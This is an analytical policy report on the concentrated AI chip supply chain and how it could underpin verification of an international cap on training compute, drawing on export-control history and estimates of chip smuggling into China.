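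Nvidia and the other American chip designers have no factories. They send their designs to a manufacturer, which builds up the circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines then remove or add material where the light fell. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a very short wavelength. ASML is the only company that makes EUV lithography machines.

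TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of the chip that does the calculations. Its production lines also serve phone and computer makers, so the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

A chip's logic can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right next to the logic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all the HBM that American chip designers use. HBM's share of the cost of an AI chip's components grew from about half in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

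The last major step is advanced packaging, which joins the logic and the memory. In TSMC's process, called CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon containing thousands of very short connections. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC has no rival of comparable scale in advanced packaging either.

| Step | Firms | Share | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
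| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | 66%, 22%, 5%, 5%, 3% | United States, except Huawei (China) |
| EUV machines | ASML | all | Netherlands |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | almost all | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all, between the three | South Korea (two), United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | nearly all, at this scale | Taiwan |

Huawei is the main exception to this chain. Chinese factories make its newer logic without EUV machines, though its output is still small.

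### Why one missing step stops production

A finished AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Suppose in one month TSMC could make logic for 300,000 chips and package 120,000, while the memory makers could supply enough for 80,000. Only 80,000 chips could be finished, and doubling the packaging lines would add none.

In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited the production of AI chips, and four American chip designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and memory became the limit. By the second half of 2025, the same four designers were buying almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

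Oye's point that a strategic embargo needs every supplier from the start applies only to firms that sell the same thing. If SK Hynix and Samsung stopped selling memory to a country, it could try to buy from Micron, so a memory embargo needs all three. But firms that perform different steps in making chips can't replace each other. If TSMC refuses to package a country's chips, it doesn't help that country that memory suppliers are still willing to sell.

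Several governments could therefore each block production alone. Taiwan could do it fastest because TSMC makes and packages the logic chips. US companies design the chips that provide about 97 percent of the computing power shipped. South Korea could not cut off memory completely, but it has two of the three suppliers, and losing them would cause a severe shortage.

The Netherlands' power over chip production would take longer to have an effect. TSMC already owns many EUV machines, and they would keep working if ASML stopped selling new ones. Production would stop growing and then decline as the machines went without spare parts and servicing.

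A government that wanted to restrict AI hardware without stopping the supply of phones would do better to target HBM and CoWoS packaging than advanced logic. HBM and CoWoS packaging go almost entirely into AI chips. Phones and personal computers use most of the advanced logic, so closing its production lines would hurt billions of people who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

If a supplier refuses to sell, buyers cannot easily pay another company to do the same production step. The American think tank CNAS (May 2026) described chip production as the binding limit on the growth of AI compute, because new capacity takes years to build. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines to equip them. Epoch AI still expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

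Concentrated chip supply also gives each supplier state power over the governments that support a cap on training, because they could offer chips as a reward for joining only while every step of the supply chain kept working. If Taiwan objected to terms that Washington and Beijing had settled without it, it could withhold chips from both. That would make a secret training run harder, but it would also remove much of the benefit that persuaded governments to join.

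### Headquarters, factories and legal authority

The last column of the table lists each company's headquarters, which may not be where its factories are. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, examines this difference across 47 countries and territories. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. A country has a "position" in an element if its companies supply it or if the work takes place on its soil.

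Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one is produced or carried out there. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts work on four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither hosting a company's headquarters nor hosting the work establishes government control. The Swiss government can give legal orders to a Swiss company whose factory is abroad, but it cannot send police there. Vietnam can close a plant on its territory, but the foreign owner can move the work elsewhere.

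Large chip companies have the same problem. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* describes SK Hynix's negotiations over licences for the equipment in its Chinese plants. South Korea has authority over the company, China over the plants' sites, and the United States over exports of much of the equipment. TSMC is expanding in Arizona. American inspectors could visit those factories without Taiwan's permission, but decisions about what to build there would still be made in Taiwan.

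Legal authority over a company also doesn't guarantee that its factories will run. An invader that captured TSMC's plants in Taiwan intact would still need Taiwanese engineers willing to work, spare parts and technicians from ASML, materials from Japan and elsewhere, and memory from Korean or American firms. The invader could easily stop others from using the factories, but would find it much harder to produce AI chips itself.

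Some governments may not realise how much power they have. Liu and Turobov read 117 policy documents and found that four of 137 elements (public subsidies, technical standards, rules on data, and datasets) accounted for about a third of all references to the elements. About a third of the elements were never mentioned. A government that has overlooked a company making an essential material is unlikely to have a law ready for licensing that company's sales.

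These counts don't rank countries by power, because each element counts as one position no matter how hard it would be to replace. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines adds no more to the Dutch total than a common input would, yet that monopoly alone makes the Netherlands very important to a compute cap.

### Two main players or many

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty. He argues that an agreement could be built around the United States and China, because they are both the main AI developers and the dominant powers, and that each could then bring in its allies.

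Barnett recognises that this could change. AI development could spread to more countries, or the world could become less divided between the two powers, leaving more states that neither can bring into an agreement. A war between them would rule out even basic talks. The Soviet pipeline dispute showed that even allies who share Washington's fears do not always follow its lead.

Ali Dasdan is much more pessimistic in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preliminary working paper. He lists five conditions that make cooperation fail, which together amount to a multiplayer prisoner's dilemma with no easy way to enforce a deal. In his view, AI meets all five and has low barriers to entry. He concludes that coordinating on transformative AI would be orders of magnitude harder than it was for nuclear weapons.

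Barnett's count fits the evidence better for training at today's frontier. At 2025 prices, the 100,000 H100s for a run of Grok 4's size would cost about $3 billion before the buildings and electricity, which is not a low barrier. Epoch AI can trace more than three-quarters of the world's AI compute to named companies from public information, which is hard to reconcile with Dasdan's view that verification is impossible.

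Part of the disagreement is over who counts as a player. Eleven competing firms have the problem Dasdan describes, because each expects the others to keep going if it stops. The American and Chinese governments could reduce the eleven players to two by passing laws that bind their own firms, but only if each government is willing and able to restrain them.

The number of players also depends on what the agreement would limit.

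| What the agreement limits | Who would have to comply | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs the size of Grok 4 | The developers of frontier models | 11 firms in 2 states |
| Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Anyone with about 1,000 H100s | Possibly thousands of owners |
| Use of a dangerous model that already exists | Anyone with a copy and a few chips | Possibly millions of small clusters |
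| Production of advanced AI chips | TSMC, ASML, the three memory makers and China's own chip-makers | 5 firms in 4 states, plus China |

The second row uses the draft treaty's ceiling. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by "everyone else" could fill more than 3,000 clusters of 1,000. Many of these chips sit in larger data centres under one owner, so there are fewer separate owners than that, but most of them would still have no part in talks between two parties.

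Dasdan's pessimism seems justified in the third row. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents of 2025 would make about 2.5 million clusters of eight. Barnett wants governments to stop anyone from training dangerous models, because governments would have little hope of controlling every copy afterwards.

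The number of chip suppliers stays the same however low the cap on training is. The two capable states could agree on a low cap between themselves, but they would need the suppliers' help to apply it to anyone else.

Barnett adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, even though most of the world's compute is in American data centres. For a fixed cap, the absolute number of chips outside the agreement matters, whatever their share of the total. If the world's stock grows tenfold while the share outside the two leading countries halves, those other countries will have five times as many chips as before.

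### What the chip suppliers need from China

The states that supply AI chips also buy from China. More than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chip-makers buy comes from China, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). China also holds about 90 percent of the rare earths that chip-making requires. These metals are used in polishing compounds, protective coatings and the powerful magnets that move parts inside chip-making machines.

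A share of 5 percent is a poor measure of the damage a cut-off would do, because production stops if one essential input is missing, however cheap it was. China's leverage depends on how many of those inputs buyers could replace, and how quickly. Other countries would need years to build enough capacity to mine and refine rare earths, even though these are not especially scarce in the ground.

The dependence is still uneven. Epoch AI traced semiconductors through trade between industries and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The estimate covers all kinds of chips, including those in cars and household appliances, so it is a better guide to how much each economy would suffer in a trade war than to which could keep making AI chips.

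China's ability to withhold rare earths could make a cap easier to accept. The threat would give the supplier states a reason to keep sending chips as long as China complied, but it would also give China a way to resist punishment if it cheated.

Withholding rare earths would probably work more slowly than a refusal by TSMC. Chip factories use small amounts, so companies and governments can store months of supply if they expect a cutoff. A country that loses access to TSMC's packaging lines gets no new chips from them and can only use the chips it already has.

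## How chip concentration would be turned into enforcement

Supplier states can refuse to sell chips, but a compute cap also has to cover the chips they have already sold and those they keep for themselves. In a July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the rule that inspectors must control hardware wherever anyone has enough of it to break the agreement, and they divide this into three tasks.

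| Task | It succeeds when | What the narrow supply chain contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Track new chips | Every new AI chip goes to a monitored site | A great deal, because a few plants make nearly all of them |
| Check monitored chips | No monitored site carries out a forbidden run | A little, because a few designers could build checks into new chips |
| Find hidden chips | No site large enough to break the cap is unknown | Almost nothing beyond old sales records |

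The last column follows from their analysis, although they don't score the tasks this way. Failure at any one task could break the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight published proposals for verifying AI agreements and found that the proposals focused most on checking monitored chips.

### Following a chip from the factory to a monitored site

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start tracking chips while their parts are being made. Monitors would work at the plants that make high-bandwidth memory and logic, then follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly into servers.

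Monitoring several steps of production lets inspectors check one plant's figures against another's. If each AI chip needs eight stacks of memory, a packaging plant that receives 800,000 stacks should produce 100,000 chips. If it reports 97,000 working chips and 2,000 failures and has no memory left over, 1,000 chips are missing, and inspectors know which plant to search. The memory also helps them tell AI chips from other kinds.

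Next, companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers. Epoch AI points out that chip designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder, so a designer's accounts may not show who ended up with the chip.

The draft treaty would fill this gap with a register. Each government would list the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in its clusters, with serial numbers where possible, and update the list at least every 90 days. The government would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, because someone might repair them.

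Sales of chips between members would normally go ahead, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. A machine can produce chips for many years, so without this rule a state could join, build up its factories and then leave.

If monitors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this power to halt production as the guarantee behind the whole tracking system. Halting production is practical because there are so few plants. Scher and colleagues think only two or three can run the TSMC process used to make most AI chips. Ansari (2026), a computer engineer who reviews the proposed monitoring tools in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that governments could confirm a shutdown from outside with satellite images and electricity records.

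A halt would be a slow penalty because existing chips would keep working for several years, and the governments that ordered it would also lose their own supply. The draft treaty includes a milder option, a yearly limit on production that would let owners replace old chips but not build up a stockpile.

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. Known factories that foreign inspectors cannot enter are a more immediate problem. Huawei's chips don't depend on TSMC's current production lines or ASML's best machines, so neither company can make China open the factories that produce them.

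Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Four percent of Nvidia's output would still be about 580,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of the year, if Nvidia kept its two-thirds share of the roughly 22 million that the main designers probably shipped in that period. The tracking system would therefore need China's consent as well as the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

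Rival governments have accepted inspectors at their factories before. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor former missile plants for 13 years, where they could weigh vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them. Chips would be harder to monitor this way because they fit in small boxes and inspectors can't easily tell what a chip does from the outside. Inspectors would probably have to work inside the chip plant, where the owner's most valuable secrets are.

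Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether tracking is technically feasible, not the legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would each verify that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

### Checking what monitored chips do

Once a chip is at a declared site, inspectors have to tell forbidden training from permitted work, and the number of companies that could have made the chip hardly affects that task.

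Enforcement could rely on training needing far more communication between chips than inference does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the data needed for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code.

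This method becomes weaker as researchers find ways to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear how far the technique can scale.

Inspectors could also check how a site had used its chips. The owner would declare what each chip had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to see whether they got the same result. If the declared work filled nearly all the available hours, too little time would be left for a forbidden training run.

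The accuracy inspectors need depends on the cap. Assume that an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 40 percent of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a run at the cap would take about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use only 1 percent of them. Inspectors would have to account for the other 99 percent to rule it out. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, a run at the cap would take the whole site nearly ten months, and inspectors should notice that even in a rough audit.

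Another difficulty with rerunning work is that owners don't want rivals to see their models or data. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they admit is hard to achieve.

If these methods failed, inspectors could have the chips switched off and confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, because each site's operator can cut the power from one place. But a government whose companies and hospitals relied on those chips would resist an order to shut them down, especially if the evidence against it was unclear.

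Checks on declared chips could also limit what someone achieves with hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a violator who develops a forbidden method on a small secret cluster, then uses it on a declared cluster large enough for the full training run. Inspectors who reviewed the training methods at the declared site might catch this, but this review would not catch a model both developed and trained on hidden chips.

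### Finding chips that nobody has declared

If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first as forbidden training runs get smaller.

The search for chips would begin with sales records, the only place where having few suppliers helps. Epoch AI has already traced most AI chips to their owners without any power to demand documents. Many of the rest belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed computing projects and research laboratories. One of these cloud companies, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of data centres in operation, so it would be easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a fuller search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

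A sales record names the buyer but may not show which building houses the chips, and the buyer may have resold them. Investigators would therefore also look for the sites where the chips are installed.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | How easy the site is to find if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
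| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Much harder, because it resembles many commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Very hard to find from outside |

Large sites stand out because of their cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually needs cooling equipment that would look out of place on an ordinary building of the same size, whereas a site with 1,000 can use the same kind as a hospital or supermarket. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

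A test with four small sites can't establish a precise limit, and the power figures are also approximate. Epoch AI's rule that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips would put 10,000 H100s closer to 14 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten themselves warn that the 10,000 figure depends on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

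The number of buildings to check also rises as the sites get smaller. According to a 2023 estimate, there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, though this probably missed some in China. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and an inspectorate of similar size could probably visit the large data centres, but not all of the small ones.

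Deliberate hiding makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't completely rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Whistleblowers could help expose a large project because it needs many people, but a small one employs fewer who might talk.

Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. Their plan would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the remainder, down to 16, over two years. A government searching its own territory could demand sales records, interview technicians and send in the police, so the plan might work against private owners. It would work much less well if the government itself were hiding the chips, because foreign inspectors would not have the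 same powers.

### How many chips a violation takes

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 1,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^17 a second and would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days.

Scher and colleagues get 12 days for the shorter run because they assume that a chip works at half its top speed and uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two sets of assumptions differ by a factor of 2.5, far less than the thousandfold gap between the caps.

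The middle estimate of smuggling into China by the end of 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is a useful reference for the number of untracked chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 in indictments and investigative reporting alone. The table shows how many chips it would take to reach each cap in one year.

| Cap | H100s needed for a one-year run | Share of 660,000 smuggled chips | Would satellites find a site of this size? |
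|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.01% | Very unlikely |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.1% | Unlikely |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 1.2% | Uncertain |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 12% | Probably, unless someone hid it well |

Published proposals cover this whole range. Of the ones Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the draft treaty has the lowest cap, a proposal from a group led by Ananthi Al Ramiah sets it at 10^25, and two others set it at 10^27.

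If inspectors recovered 99.9 percent of the smuggled chips, the remaining 660 would still be enough for eight secret runs of 10^24 FLOP, each lasting a year. If they recovered 90 percent, 66,000 chips would remain, but one group holding all of them would need more than a year to finish a single run forbidden by a cap of 10^27 FLOP. Longer runs give inspectors more time to find them.

Smuggled chips are scattered among many owners, so the comparison exaggerates what any one violator could do. But the hidden site does not have to be in China, and the untracked total includes chips in other countries. Enforcing the 10^24 cap would depend almost entirely on getting nearly every owner to declare their chips, while under a 10^27 cap governments could miss many small clusters without missing a violation. Enforcement would therefore become harder each time algorithmic progress led governments to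 lower the cap.

### Is the monitoring technology ready?

Supporters of an early agreement argue that human inspectors can do what verification technology can't yet do. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Greater access to buildings can often substitute for advanced technology, and they conclude that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon.

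*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly combines cameras and inspections with suppliers' records, satellite images and public information, so that one method might catch what another missed. Suppliers' records are useful for more than chips, because data centres also need many other specialised parts. Scher and colleagues think their own plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today.

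Inspection on this scale has precedents. The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and materials. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant.

Ansari, by contrast, emphasises how much of the technology is missing. He assessed 20 monitoring and enforcement tools and found that the most useful for a treaty were also the least developed.

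| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, export controls |
| Needs engineering work | A chip register, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant FLOP counters inside chips, proof of what a training run did, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve it |

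An H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, so inspectors couldn't trust them if the owner wanted to cheat. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic was 95 percent accurate in tests with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it on users who try to fool it.

Ansari cites an estimate that reliable counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies had begun in April 2026, when he published his review, the counters would have become common between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues hope to move faster by adding security devices to existing chips, which they think could take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

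The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Ansari also rates inspections as usable now, and Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the tools they describe need years of research. The main question is whether governments would accept large numbers of foreign inspectors in their most sensitive data centres while waiting for less intrusive tools. As of 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to such inspections.

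Location checks are the new technology closest to use. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored on the chip, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Virginia gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in China. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

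Nvidia has developed optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks for advanced AI chips. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

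In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, expects location checks to generate leads and raise costs for smugglers at a feasible price, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's weaknesses. It recommends combining location checks with physical inspections, so that someone can look in person when a chip appears to be in the wrong place.

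These checks would be less useful for enforcing a cap than for enforcing export controls. They can show where a chip is, but not whether it is training a forbidden model. They are also designed to catch smugglers, while a cap has to work against governments. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, and governments have better laboratories for extracting one than smugglers do.

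Ansari argues that chips don't need to be tamper-proof. It may be enough that tampering leaves traces inspectors can find, since even a government would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about someone secretly changing the design or the manufacturing process, which would affect every chip at once. The industry's concentration is therefore a weakness as well as a strength, since one compromised supplier could undermine the checks everywhere.

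The same few suppliers could build remote off-switches into every new chip. One proposed design would cut a chip to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence expired. Buyers would have good reason to object, because the licence issuer could disable their computers over an unrelated dispute. Some designers propose requiring several governments to agree, but nobody has worked out the details.

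Any such feature also depends on today's suppliers still making most of the world's chips when it is ready, and at first only new chips would have it. The main designers have probably already shipped about 42 million H100-equivalents without it, and for now governments would have to send people to check those chips.

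## What export controls since 2022 show about chokepoints

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to hold back China's AI by restricting the chips and chip-making machines that Chinese companies can buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, has done this without the inspectors and registers that a compute cap would need. Washington has also pressed other supplier states to join in. Nobody else has used chokepoints against a rival's AI on this scale, so these controls are the best available evidence of how well chokepoints work. However, they limit only what China can obtain, not what American companies can train.

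### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| June and July 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan impose their own licences on chip-making equipment |
| October 2023 | Washington tightens the chip limits and claims authority over more Dutch machines |
| January 2025 | Washington announces the AI Diffusion Rule, which rations chips for much of the world |
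| May 2025 | Washington says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | Washington allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China |
| November 2026 | Washington restricts Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the original limits after a year. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) went much further. It let each country in a middle tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A country whose government adopted matching controls could import up to twice as many, and cloud companies vetted by the US government could build data centers in these countries outside the limit.

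At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 50,000 H100s would take about ten months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, but only 14 hours to complete one of 10^24 FLOP. The Diffusion Rule would therefore have kept most countries behind the frontier, but it would not have stopped them from exceeding a low cap on training compute. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule after four months.

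Policy on particular chips changed direction even more often. Nvidia had designed its H20 to stay under the limits, with about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed. Washington required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports. When Washington allowed the faster H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

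The conditions published in the Federal Register cap shipments to China at half the number of the same chip sold in the United States. Sellers may not divert scarce factory capacity from American customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users. These conditions are the closest the controls have come to the conditional supply that a cap on AI training would need, in which a country gets chips as long as it follows the rules.

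Few chips have entered mainland China on those terms. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had done so by November 2026. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping them despite holding some licences. Beijing has not let in the large shipment waiting in Hong Kong.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to Chinese-owned companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. Rhodium Group's figures imply about 15,800 points for an H100, which puts the threshold at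 roughly 760 H100s. That many would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days, so the American limit on rented computing is about as strict as the lowest published proposal for a cap.

Data centres already over the threshold have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving those customers. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass the chips on. It exempts American-owned buyers.

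### How the other supplier states came to join

The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines from China since 2019. But Chinese factories could still make fairly advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which ASML sells in competition with Nikon of Japan. Washington therefore needed both the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports, as one would expect from Oye's point about embargoes. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023.

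The Dutch side is better documented because Dylan, a former British AI policy official, interviewed senior American and Dutch officials for *Challenges to Chokepoints* after they had left government. In October 2022 Washington restricted 11 types of American equipment before its allies had agreed to anything, partly to show them that it would share the cost. President Biden raised DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month. The Dutch licensing rule followed in June.

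ASML used the delay to keep shipping to China under new Dutch licences, which ran until January 2024. It reportedly sent 21 DUV machines there in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. American officials objected when they found out, and the Dutch government revoked licences for two models. Serious talks about a compute cap would probably set off a similar rush to buy chips.

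Washington could also act without Dutch consent. In October 2023 it claimed authority over some ASML machines that contained any American technology at all. The Dutch matched that rule in September 2024, which let them decide on those exports themselves again. The former officials agreed that the Netherlands would not have acted when it did without American pressure.

ASML's monopoly gave the Dutch little bargaining power. Washington could have gone further with its foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, and no former American official named Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting. The officials wanted to preserve their alliances, and some worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts.

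The Dutch position was weak because ASML also depends on the United States. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for its EUV machines, and it holds the technology under an American government licence. Cutting off American customers would have ruined ASML's business and invited retaliation in finance or defence. Dylan concludes that a middle-sized state gains leverage only if the larger power cannot replace what the smaller state controls, would lose more from a cut-off than the smaller state, and could not win by escalating. The Netherlands clearly met only the first condition.

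This is only one negotiation, and former American officials may be reluctant to admit that a small ally worried them. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so nobody knows how Washington would have reacted. It is clearer that the coalition has lasted four years because its strongest member could compel the others but mostly chose to persuade them.

That arrangement has drawbacks for the allies. In 2024, 70 percent of ASML's DUV immersion sales came from China, so Dutch industry had a lot to lose. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that frequent reversals in American policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

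### What the controls have kept from China

Estimates of China's position differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| What is counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips by number, projected for end of 2025 | 4.6 million | 14.3 million |
| Computing power of known clusters, May 2025 | 15% of the world total | about 75% |
| Computing power owned, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | just over 5% of the world total | the five largest owners alone have 71% |

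The first row comes from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study by a Washington research centre, and the others from Epoch AI. Chip counts overstate China's computing power because so many of its chips are slow. Chinese buyers acquired nearly 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, but ChinaTalk calculates that these amount to about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

The H20 also shows that a limit on each chip's speed has to come with a limit on the number of chips. It has a fast connection to its memory, so it is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' questions, but it is much worse at training. A cap that let China run models but not train very large ones might use chips like this. But 224,000 H100-equivalents, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could still repeat the Grok 4 training run in a little over two months, if one developer could gather them and make them work together.

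China's share of company-owned compute has been falling, according to Epoch AI. The controls do not explain all of this, because American companies have been buying chips very quickly and Beijing has been rejecting some. Still, Chinese companies seem to be short of compute. Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

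Export controls have affected Chinese models much less than Chinese hardware. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, partly because of an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). Chatham House points to DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals by making better use of memory and synthetic data.

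CSIS suggests that a large gap in chips produces only a modest gap in models because the gap in models depends on whether one Chinese laboratory can gather enough chips in one place. At the time of the study, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. CSIS expects gathering enough to become much harder by 2030, when one model may need millions. A country's total chip supply is therefore a poor guide to whether someone there could break a compute cap.

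### Chips that reached China anyway

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips combines two methods. One starts with chips that went missing outside China, using indictments and press investigations. The other starts with the number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China and how much each sells.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
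| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, missing chips | 2024 and 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, dealers | 2024 and 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

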